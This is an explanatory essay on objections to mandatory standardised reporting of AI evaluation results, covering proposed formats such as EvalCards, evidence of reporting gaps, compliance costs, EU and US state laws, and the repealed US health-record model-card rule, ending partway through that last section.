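# Objections to mandatory standardised reporting of AI evaluations

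## What a standardised evaluation report is and who must file one

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, run under stated conditions. Developers publish the results in research papers, release blogs, technical appendices, leaderboards and model download pages, each with its own terms and layout. A standardised evaluation report collects the results in a common set of fields, such as the scoring rule, the wording of the prompt and the name of whoever ran the test. Names for these reports include cards, labels and model reports.

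Some researchers have argued that developers should have to produce standardised evaluation reports, and the European Union and several US states have passed laws that require some developers to disclose some of their test results. Developers object to the work and the exposure. Many researchers think it is too early to fix a format while testing methods are still changing, and civil-society groups and auditors doubt the worth of a report that nobody checks. The strength of each objection depends on what a law would require, which varies a good deal between proposals.

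Most of these formats are based on the model card, a document in which a developer describes its own model. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, a model card covers basic information, intended and foreseeable uses, performance measurements, the data behind training and evaluation, and ethical caveats. A system card does the same for a whole product, which may combine several models. Developers write both voluntarily and in widely varying detail. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model gave the share of training data from each source, while its card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of public data. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, dataset and training method from its technical report on the model. NTIA complained that readers cannot tell whether such a gap reflects a decision to withhold information or some feature of the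 system. Its examples concern training data more than test results, but the same problem arises when a developer reports a score without the test conditions.

### One filled card

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short format for evaluations alone, to accompany the model card. Its example card covers OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model openly released by the Allen Institute for AI. The card first lists the modalities tested (text in, text out) and the languages tested (English only). These entries describe the tests and not the training, since a developer may train a model on a hundred languages and test it in a few. The results follow, with the metric moved to the last column and a dash where the card has no entry.

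| Ability | Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Score with other prompting | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 61.3 (CoT) | – | Exact match |
| Knowledge | PopQA | – | 23.2 (15-shot) | Exact match |
| Knowledge | TruthfulQA | – | 56.5 (6-shot) | Multiple choice-2 |
| Reasoning | BBH | – | 51.4 (3-shot CoT) | Exact match |
| Reasoning | DROP | – | 60.5 (3-shot) | F1 |
| Maths | GSM8K | – | 85.1 (8-shot CoT) | Exact match |
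| Maths | MATH | – | 32.5 (4-shot CoT) | Flexible exact match |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval2 | 29.1 | – | Length-controlled win rate |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 72.3 | – | Pass@1 |
| Safety | Tülu 3 Safety | 80.6 | – | – |

Each row lists an ability and the benchmark used to measure it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, called the metric, that evaluators apply to many models. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of school-level maths word problems. Exact match counts an answer only if it agrees with the reference answer, whereas F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. The two score columns also record the type of prompt. In a zero-shot test the model receives only the question, while an 8-shot test puts eight solved examples before it. "CoT", for chain of thought, means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The 85.1 on GSM8K is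 therefore a score with eight worked examples and written reasoning, so comparing it with another model's zero-shot score would mean comparing two different tests.

The card ends with two footnotes. One states that the IFEval prompt was the "loose" one, and the other that the safety score is a single average over six datasets. The card has no field for the harness, the software around a model that sets its prompts, tools and limits during a test. A developer who wants to describe the harness has to use the footnotes.

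Dhar and colleagues compiled this card themselves. It took time because they had to look up metrics in cited papers and on benchmark websites, even though the Allen Institute publishes more than most developers. Only three of the nine capability results have a zero-shot score, the one condition the format calls for in every result so that readers can compare models.

A revised *EvalCards*, which cites work from 2026, has two further cards with more gaps. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly licensed model, gives no metric for six of eleven capability results and no safety evaluation. The card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 gives no metric for any of thirteen capability results and no safety results, although Google's release blog mentioned an internal safety review. Three models are only an illustration, and a blank means that Dhar and colleagues could not find the information in public,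 so the developer may well have had it on file.

### The duties to test, to report and to use a set format

Debates about mandatory evaluation reporting often conflate three duties, which can be distinguished in the OLMo example. A duty to test would require the Allen Institute to measure, say, how often its model produces toxic text, even if it had not planned to. A duty to report would require it to disclose what it had measured, in any form it liked, including a long technical paper. A duty of format would require it to put those results into the columns above, with the metric and the prompt filled in. A testing standard governs which tests to run or pass, while a reporting standard governs how to describe them.

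Duties to test, to publish and to use a standard format can each exist without the others. A legislature can require tests but let the regulator keep the results on file, or require a public report but let the company choose its format. An objection to one duty may therefore not apply to another. The price of computing is an argument against requiring more tests, but hardly against standardising how developers describe tests they have already run. Fear of exposure applies to any duty to publish, whatever the format.

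EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues, is a mild reporting standard that asks developers to report whatever evaluations they have run. It sets no list of benchmarks and does not insist on completeness, partly to spare small organisations that cannot afford large test suites. The first version mentions minimum mandatory fields, tied to regulation, only as a subject for future work. Complying could still require new tests, however, because EvalCards expects a zero-shot result alongside any other result, and a developer may not have one. Dhar and colleagues also remark that a team able to train a model with billions of parameters can probably afford a standard suite of tests. In the revision, they say less about affordability and more about enforcement. They now want processes that enforce reporting formats and a clear way for outsiders to challenge published claims.

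Evaluation Cards, a separate project with a similar name, is a live platform that fills in reports from public sources. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, call it a permissive reporting standard. Nobody has to complete every field, a partial record is still useful, and the platform shows readers what is missing without awarding grades or setting a pass mark. Reuel and colleagues are sceptical of new forms for evaluators to fill in by hand, because these duplicate work already done for model and system cards and few developers adopted earlier forms.

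In 2024 Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues published the CLeAR (comparable, legible, actionable and robust) Documentation Framework. They hold that documentation should be mandatory in the creation, use and sale of datasets, models and AI systems. Their "documentation" covers much more than evaluation results, and the framework consists of principles with guidance on how to apply them. They want documents to follow a well-defined format that permits comparison, but they do not expect a single approach to fit every case. They also describe documentation as "necessary but not sufficient for accountability".

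Critics and supporters of a mandatory report with a fixed set of evaluation fields therefore have to assemble the idea from several proposals. EvalCards and Evaluation Cards specify detailed fields but do not ask legislators to require them now. CLeAR calls for mandatory reporting but does not provide a form. An objection that defeats the combined proposal might not defeat any of the individual ones.

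### The evidence that current reporting falls short

The largest body of evidence comes from the Evaluation Cards platform. Reuel and colleagues derived its reporting framework from a review of 52 papers, selected from 748 candidates, and refined the platform through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff between February and April 2026. The working version has 28 fields, which software fills from model catalogues, benchmark descriptions written with a language model's help, and a community repository of test results. The corpus covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. The paper's abstract differs from its body, giving 10 interviews and 101,843 results.

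Reuel and colleagues first asked whether an engineer could rerun each test. For an ordinary test, the record had to contain only the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, it also had to contain the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. None of the results for agents included an evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

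The benchmark descriptions were also thin. The median benchmark had three of the schema's 28 fields filled (10.7%). Readers could rarely check one report against another, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). That threshold does not account for ordinary sampling variation, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

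A first-party report comes from the model's developer, and a third-party report comes from someone independent. Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark that had both, developers' reports had on average 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields filled, and third-party reports had 16.6%. This fits the proponents' claim that developers will not volunteer such details. But the independent evaluators, who had less to protect, also left about five-sixths of the fields empty, so habit and poor tools probably explain some of the omissions.

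It is hard to tell how much these numbers reflect what developers reported and how much they reflect the software that gathered the data. The platform draws on test software, leaderboards and contributed records, so it may count a temperature setting as missing when a developer gave it deep in a PDF. A figure of exactly 0.0% could be a result of this. The fields on a benchmark's design come from a matching description, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had, so the median benchmark had little chance of a good score. The platform itself introduced at least one of the fields with no entries, which records whether a benchmark is still in use and can be filled only by voluntary disclosure.

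Reuel and colleagues reply that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That seems right as an account of what a reader can find in one place. It is weaker as proof that developers withhold information, and it cannot show what a legal duty would change, because nobody in the corpus was required to fill in these fields.

### Two objections that EvalCards answered itself

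The "Alternative Views" section in the first version of *EvalCards* answers two objections. First, a developer may object that it already evaluates its models internally, and that publishing the results would add to its workload and put its reputation at risk, especially when a model does well on some tests and badly on others. Dhar and colleagues reply that the EU AI Act and guidelines in the United States and Britain are starting to require transparency, so structured disclosure may become mandatory anyway. They add that a company that adopts the format early prepares for audits and gains credibility, and that even a visible blank helps readers because it keeps them from assuming that a test was run when it wasn't.

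This is reasonable advice to a company, but it is nearly circular as a defence of a mandate, because the prospect of a law is not a reason to pass it. Dhar and colleagues do not estimate the hours involved or dispute that a poor score can hurt. Their remark about blanks is the one point that also applies to a legal duty, because it describes a benefit to readers that a company choosing its own layout would have little reason to provide.

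The researcher objects that the right evaluation depends on the task and on the people who will use the model, and that the field has not settled what makes a benchmark good, so a fixed format may be premature. Dhar and colleagues answer that EvalCards "do not enforce benchmark choices" and only require clarity about what a developer tested and how. The distinction between a testing standard and a reporting standard matters here, because a developer can report which maths benchmark it used without knowing which is best. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the card's fields. Including a column for zero-shot scores involves a judgement about which prompt makes models comparable, and six of the nine capability rows on the OLMo card leave that column empty.

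Neither objection covers the complaint that nobody verifies the reports. Elsewhere in the same version, Dhar and colleagues do warn of compliance washing, in which a developer meets a disclosure duty with incomplete, selective or weak content. The main text of the revision no longer includes the "Alternative Views". The revision adds a block for third-party risk assessments, with space for the evaluator's name and a link to the assessment, but the block is empty on all three sample cards.

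The revision is also more cautious about what the format achieves. Dhar and colleagues now write that its usefulness "remains to be established through empirical validation", and they propose studies that would measure both the effort of writing a card and how well readers understand it. Reuel and colleagues also have yet to run systematic usability tests, though their interviewees mostly liked the platform and one said it saved a great deal of time.

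### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Governments have so far legislated mainly on testing and disclosure, and have specified the reporting format only loosely. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which the revised *EvalCards* cites, contains the clearest duty to test. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model and test it adversarially, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, ready for regulators. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties.

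California chose disclosure in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since January 2026. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends California's choice, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That argument supports a duty to report but weighs somewhat against a fixed list of fields.

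New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports for their models. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and imposes duties similar to California's. It adds independent compliance audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*.

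According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, two California laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, and specify what an audit report must contain. They do not require any developer to commission an audit, so they regulate the contents of a report without creating a duty to report.

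Further proposals arrived in the autumn. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that California recommended more legislation on 18 November, including continuing oversight of developers. In Congress, the emphasis has moved towards testing by outsiders. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside companies, whereas the other two would rely on independent verification organisations. The comparison focuses on who tests models and who can stop a release, and does not cover how results should be laid out.

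A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would require both reporting and a government review before release. Two House members introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models, along with information about their safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. The test information would go to the agency, not to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Representative Ted Lieu was drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. By then, the White House had also given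 frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

The closest thing to a compulsory common format was a federal rule on health-record software, since repealed, that listed 31 items for predictive AI tools. The laws on general-purpose and frontier models require less. The Allen Institute would not have to file the OLMo card, the example at the start of this section, anywhere, because the state laws apply to frontier developers and the EU exempts openly licensed models without systemic risk from the documentation duty. The entries below for New York and Illinois are based on The Paypers and Tam.

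| Law | Who must comply | What it requires on evaluations | Format | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models; the duty to test applies to those with systemic risk | Model evaluations and adversarial testing; technical documentation with results | Annex lists minimum contents | No, for regulators on request |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that sign it | Model report on systemic risks, with evaluation results | Required contents, no common results table | Report goes to the EU's AI Office; public summary where necessary |
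| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report for each new frontier model; large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Statute lists topics, no common template | Yes, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports for models | No common template | Yes |
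| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Duties similar to California's; annual independent compliance audits from 2028 | Similar to California's | Safety frameworks |
| US health-software rule (repealed) | Developers of certified health-record software | Information on predictive AI tools, including measures of performance | Fixed list of 31 source attributes | To users of the software |

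## The objection that reporting costs developers too much

A developer that has to publish its evaluations could face four costs. Staff must write up the tests the company has already run. The company may run extra tests because the form has a field for them. It has to update the report when it releases a new version, and it may have to file similar reports under several laws. Published estimates of compliance cost rarely separate these items, although the remedy for a few minutes of typing is quite different from the remedy for a $9,500 test run.

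### Writing up tests already run

Dhar and colleagues have not yet measured how long an EvalCard takes to complete, so these figures are only illustrative. A company that releases 12 models a year, runs 30 evaluations on each and completes 28 fields per evaluation (the number in the Evaluation Cards schema) would have 10,080 fields to fill. At two minutes a field, this would take 336 hours, or a little over eight weeks of one person's time. If software filled 80% of the fields, about 67 hours of work would remain.

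Many fields describe the benchmark, so they stay the same from one model release to the next. For example, the description of what GSM8K tests is the same for every model. If half the fields are like this, a company that uses the same 30 benchmarks all year has to fill in that half only once for each benchmark.

| Method (illustrative) | Hours on benchmark fields | Hours on fields about each run | Total |
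|---|---|---|---|
| Staff fill every field each time | 168 | 168 | 336 |
| Software fills 80% of all fields | 33.6 | 33.6 | 67.2 |
| Staff write each benchmark description once | 14 | 168 | 182 |
| Descriptions written once, software fills 80% of the rest | 14 | 33.6 | 47.6 |

Some of this software already exists. The platform built by Reuel and colleagues automatically fills its reports with test results from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and database. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the database holds more than 22,000 model results, converted from 31 formats. Converters handle logs from several common testing programs, so developers who use those programs can export most run settings without retyping them. Although IBM helps lead the project and has an interest in its success, the converters are working tools.

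The 80% saving assumes that software fills the hard fields as readily as the easy ones. If one field in five takes ten minutes and the others take almost no time, the average is still two minutes, but software that fills only the easy fields saves almost nothing. This is fairly realistic, because a temperature setting is usually in the log, whereas Dhar and colleagues had to search cited papers to find out which metric a score used. Reuel and colleagues left some items out of their platform, including pilot runs and changes made partway through a test, because published sources seldom mention them. Only someone involved in the test can supply that information.

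Staff would also need to do some checking of the fields that software fills in automatically. One source may call a model "gpt-4" and another "gpt-4-0613", and if the software matches the names wrongly, it will attach a score to the wrong model. That is a nuisance in a voluntary database, but a company would have to answer for the same error in a legal filing. Spending 15 seconds on each of the 8,064 fields filled by software in the example would take staff another 34 hours.

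Reporting also creates work that has little to do with the number of fields. In their revised proposal, Dhar and colleagues want developers to provide a form for challenging a report, name the team that responds, and publish deadlines for its decisions. A popular model could attract many challenges. They also suggest that later versions might include response speed, computing cost and environmental impact. Each addition may be reasonable, but such additions can turn a short form into a long one, and length was one of their original complaints about model cards.

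### Running tests to fill a field

Extra tests can cost far more than paperwork, especially tests of agents, which call the model many times on each task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected prices for a range of benchmarks. Hugging Face hosts AI models and the Every Eval Ever database, where the article asks readers to share results, so the company has some reason to stress the waste in repeated testing. *EarlyEval* (2026) and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) also report high costs and propose cheaper methods. *CFAgentBench* (2026) introduces a small benchmark of construction-finance tasks and presents its low price as an advantage. *Video2World* (2026) gives more recent costs for agents that write simulations from video.

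| Test | What the price covers | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | One model, 40 tasks, five attempts each | $0.78–$2.98 for open models; an estimated $12–$57 for Claude models | *CFAgentBench* |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | One run | Median of $163 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| Eight agent benchmarks | One agent | Median of about $800 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
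| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | One agent | $7.80–$2,829 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench (replicating research papers) | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Video2World | Nine methods, 222 tasks | About $9,700, plus 286 GPU-hours | *Video2World* |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | Hugging Face |

Most of these figures reflect what an outsider pays to use a model through its developer's interface. A developer testing its own model pays for the hardware and electricity but not the list price. The figures therefore reflect the costs of independent testers better than those of the companies that would have to report.

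The strongest reply to the computing objection is that a duty to report only the tests a developer has run adds none of these costs. EvalCards mostly takes this approach, though it also expects a zero-shot result. Dhar and colleagues originally had a second reply, that a team able to train a large model can afford to test it. This is true of frontier developers. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, far more than the cost of running even PaperBench.

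It doesn't hold for everyone else. A small laboratory may adapt an existing model for very little money but be unable to afford the respected benchmarks. In some scientific fields, testing takes more computation than training. Evaluating a new model design on The Well, a collection of physics and biology datasets, requires training it 80 times, for up to 12 hours each time on one high-end processor, or up to 960 processor-hours in total. In the revision, Dhar and colleagues say that reports should "not mandate evaluations that can lead to undue compute requirements". This is a better rule, though a regulator would still have to decide what "undue" means for companies of very different sizes.

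The wording of a single field can also change the cost of reporting. AI 800-2, the US standards agency's draft guide to benchmark testing, recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). A developer can calculate a standard error across the questions in a single run, but a field for consistency over eight attempts would require eight runs. Hugging Face estimates that this would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000. Readers have good reason to want the consistency figure, because on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when evaluators measured consistency over eight. A form could include the field and accept "not measured" as an answer, so that readers would know the score's reliability is unknown.

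Testing methods that use less computing are of limited help. Hugging Face reports that, for fixed sets of questions, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best reduction is by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Keeping the ranking also doesn't ensure that the scores are accurate, and a report has to contain accurate scores.

Paperwork adds proportionally more to the cost of cheap tests. If an hour of staff time costs $100, again as an illustration, then filling in 28 fields at two minutes each costs about $93 per evaluation. That is 1% of the price of a PaperBench run but more than the price of running CFAgentBench on any of the models in the table. A developer that runs many small tests and must write up each one by hand might reasonably decide to run fewer. Automatic filling matters most for these tests, because it keeps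 a reporting requirement from discouraging testing.

### Updating the report at each release

The first version of EvalCards asks developers to update the card at each major version and after significant fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). If only three of the 12 releases in the example needed an updated card, the work would fall from 336 hours to 84. Readers would then know less about the other nine, even though some minor updates change how a model behaves.

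Old scores are a harder issue. A developer can carry them forward, marked with the version it tested, at almost no cost. But if the law requires fresh results, the developer must test again and bear the computing costs described above. *EarlyEval* puts one pass of SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars and notes that a development cycle may involve dozens of passes.

"Report whatever you have run", taken literally, would also cover every internal test of every unfinished model. The developers of Pythia, a family of research models, saved 2,464 intermediate versions, and evaluating such versions can cost more than the original training. EvalCards attaches the report to a release, and a law would need to do the same explicitly. Otherwise it would penalise the developers who monitor their models most closely.

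Time may be scarcer than money just before a launch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. A report due on launch day takes time from the same people. A short grace period for the written report would give them more time, but buyers would make their first decisions without it.

Reporting also saves money, mostly for people other than the developer. Hugging Face describes a laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run much the same test because none of them can reuse the others' records. Dhar and colleagues likewise expect reports from developers to prevent repeated runs. Because developers pay for the reports and outsiders get the savings, developers will probably report less voluntarily than would be worthwhile overall. This shortfall is a better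 economic argument for a mandate than the claim that reporting is easy.

The size of the saving is uncertain. Hugging Face claims that if each expensive result served two users, the field would save more than from every compression method combined. It gives no calculation, and the savings it reports from compressing agent tests are as large or larger. Outsiders also need the detailed record of what the agent did if they are to use a result instead of running the test again, and a one-page card does not contain that record.

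### Filing under several laws

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists overlapping measures in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The measures share their main aims but differ in the details. A developer has 15 days to report a safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York also requires developers to register and lets its regulators write more rules, so the two states' requirements could diverge further.

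CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that no single federal law exists to replace these. Congress has several candidates. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combines disclosure with independent audits (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In October an advocacy group proposed also requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

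If five governments each designed their own results form and staff completed every one from scratch, the 336 hours in the example would become 1,680, close to a full working year. If all five accepted one form, the company would write up its results once and send them to all five. The duplication therefore comes largely from the lack of a standard format. It is an argument against a common format only if governments add one without withdrawing the reports they already require. A common results form would not remove the differences in incident deadlines and registration.

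Europe has gone furthest towards a shared procedure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form, which the European think tank interface calls user-friendly. Regulators presume that companies following the Code comply with the AI Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects this to reduce their administrative burden. But the law firm Latham & Watkins warned in *EU AI Act* that the Code's detailed guidelines on compliance and audits may conflict with companies' existing procedures. The warning is plausible for a large developer that set up its safety process before the Code appeared, though a firm that sells compliance advice has some interest in finding difficulties.

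### Published estimates of compliance cost

Writing about the EU AI Act repeatedly cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses these figures to support its argument that companies have an incentive to evade the Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) uses them to support its argument that compliance will have to be automatic, and traces the 17% to a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues, made three years before the Act became law. Neither work gives a separate cost for reporting evaluations. Both figures are upper bounds for compliance as a whole, which can include legal advice and changes to the product.

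The American Enterprise Institute, which generally prefers light regulation, published an estimate of compliance hours in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* The author asked chatbots to act as compliance officers under a Californian rule on risk assessments. Claude and Grok projected 400 to 580 hours in the first year, compared with an official estimate of 120, and 150 to 240 hours a year after that, compared with 18 to 36. The author took the gap as a sign that governments underestimate these costs. Governments may well do so, but the chatbots had no records of actual hours to consult, and both may have repeated the same commentary from their training data.

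AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used four language models in a similar way and estimated a cost of $2 million to $6 million per company over a decade. That bill, AB 1018, covered automated decisions across business, and its definitions were so broad that a state agency worried they could include Excel workbooks. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to fill in a form for benchmark results. Companies could provide better evidence if they recorded how long staff spent on their first reports under California's SB 53.

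### Who objects and who supports a mandate

The large laboratories disagree among themselves. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among those who defended SB 53's approach as a protection for the public. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act, which is a different objection from saying that reporting takes too many hours of work.

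Trade associations, including Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, lobbied against SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in start-ups, has argued that a patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups most because they lack the legal departments of their larger rivals. The firm has a financial interest in this argument, but its point about fixed costs is sound, because learning what a law requires takes a company with ten employees about as long as one with ten thousand.

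The same reasoning is a reason for some caution about support from the largest companies. They can absorb a fixed cost that is harder for competitors to bear, and a national rule might save them from having to follow several state ones. A company can also call for mandatory safety rules without committing to a common reporting format. Sceptics of regulation also hold more varied views than the cost estimates suggest. In its October report on the state laws, AEI called mandated transparency the right starting point.

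### Exemptions for smaller developers

Legislators have mostly answered the cost objection by leaving small companies out. California applies its fuller duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York and Illinois use the same threshold. In the worked example, 336 hours at $100 an hour comes to $33,600, which is less than 0.01% of that revenue. Even if every field took ten minutes, the total would be $168,000. The cost of writing up tests is therefore a very weak objection for the companies these laws now cover in full.

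Supporters of SB 53 made a similar point before it passed. A California Legislature analysis quotes their argument that the bill covered only companies training models with at least 10^26 computing operations, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars to do so. New York's original bill used the same computing threshold and applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). It also covered smaller models derived from large ones.

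A revenue threshold shows whether a company can afford the work, while a threshold based on training compute is a rough guide to what the model can do. A well-funded start-up may train a powerful model long before it earns $500 million, and a revenue test alone would exempt it. A spending test misses more models over time if training becomes cheaper. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* described a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, to cover companies that reach either $100 million a year in spending on training compute or $500 million a year in AI revenue. This would include some companies that a single test would miss, but some of those have little income to pay for compliance. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions California faces in implementing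 SB 53.

Open-source developers often receive a separate exemption. The EU exempts most openly licensed models from its documentation duty, and a bipartisan House bill described in FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* would exempt "fully open-source" models altogether. These exemptions are understandable because many open-source developers earn nothing from a release. But anyone can download and build on their models, and an open licence does not guarantee a clear account of the tests. Qwen3-4B-Base, the openly licensed model whose sample card had many gaps, would fall under the EU exemption.

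A complete exemption may save small developers less work than its supporters suppose. A small developer with two releases a year and ten evaluations of each would have 560 fields to fill, which would take about 19 hours at the earlier rate. A form with ten fields per evaluation would take less than seven hours. The shorter form would omit some detail, but an exemption could leave readers with no report at all. The House bill offers small and new businesses another form of relief, a three-month grace period during which they could meet a technically qualified government representative.

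Under mandatory reporting, a volunteer who publishes dozens of slightly modified models could have to fill in more forms than a company with two products, and fear of a penalty might stop that volunteer from publishing at all. A legislature can probably not reasonably ask such people for more than a voluntary report, filled in from the test logs as far as possible.

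## The US rule on AI model cards in health records and its repeal

Most published estimates of reporting costs are forecasts, but the US government has actually tried mandatory reporting for AI tools in health-record software. It required developers to provide a fixed set of facts about each tool, known as a model card, and later decided that the benefits did not justify the effort. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, finalised the requirement in December 2023 in a rule called HTI-1. Developers had to comply by the end of 2024. A year later ONC proposed dropping the requirement in another rule, HTI-5, and it published the final version on 28 October 2026. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, so model cards will have been compulsory for almost exactly two years.

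### What went on a card

ONC certifies health-record software against a list of technical criteria. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and clinicians need certified products to earn certain Medicare payments and avoid reductions (National Law Review, 2026). In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A condition of certification therefore affects nearly every American hospital.

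The cards covered software features that help clinicians make decisions. Some apply rules from medical guidelines, for example to warn about a drug allergy. Others, which ONC calls predictive, use patterns in past patients' records, for example to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. HTI-1 required developers to give 31 facts, called source attributes and sorted into nine groups, for each predictive tool they supplied. ONC calls this set of facts an AI model card.

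| Group | Number of attributes | What the card had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed and funded the tool, and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Which patients the training data included; whether the tool uses data such as race, sex or age |
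| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on data from another source, where and how |
| Measures of performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's own test data and on outside data; studies of the effect on patients |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks validity and fairness after installation, and the local results |
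| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

Validity here means roughly how accurate the tool is, and fairness means whether it works about equally well for different groups of patients. A hospital reading the card for a sepsis tool would learn, for example, that the developer had tested the tool on records from two teaching hospitals, and whether anyone had repeated the test at a rural one.

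HTI-1 required developers to report information about their AI tools in a set format. It set no pass mark and prescribed no benchmark or metric, so two developers could measure accuracy in different ways. A developer that had never tested its tool on outside data could mark the attributes for external testing as unavailable. It could not do the same for results on its own test data, so the rule also required a small amount of testing.

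The cards were not public. Developers had to make them available to "a limited set of identified users", as Healthcare Dive put it when ONC finalised the rule. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, the description had to be in plain language and could appear on the screen, in a further menu or behind a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised clinicians to tell their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A clinician who has to ask for a card is unlikely to come across it during an appointment.

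Developers filled in the cards for predictive tools they supplied as part of their certified product, including tools that another company had built. If a hospital built a tool itself or bought one separately, the record software only had to provide fields for the hospital's staff to fill in. A start-up that sold directly to hospitals had no duty under HTI-1 to fill in the cards.

The rule also required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress* divides this duty into risk analysis, risk mitigation and risk governance. Developers had to review this material every year. HTI-5 removes the risk-management duties along with the cards.

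### The argument that nobody read them

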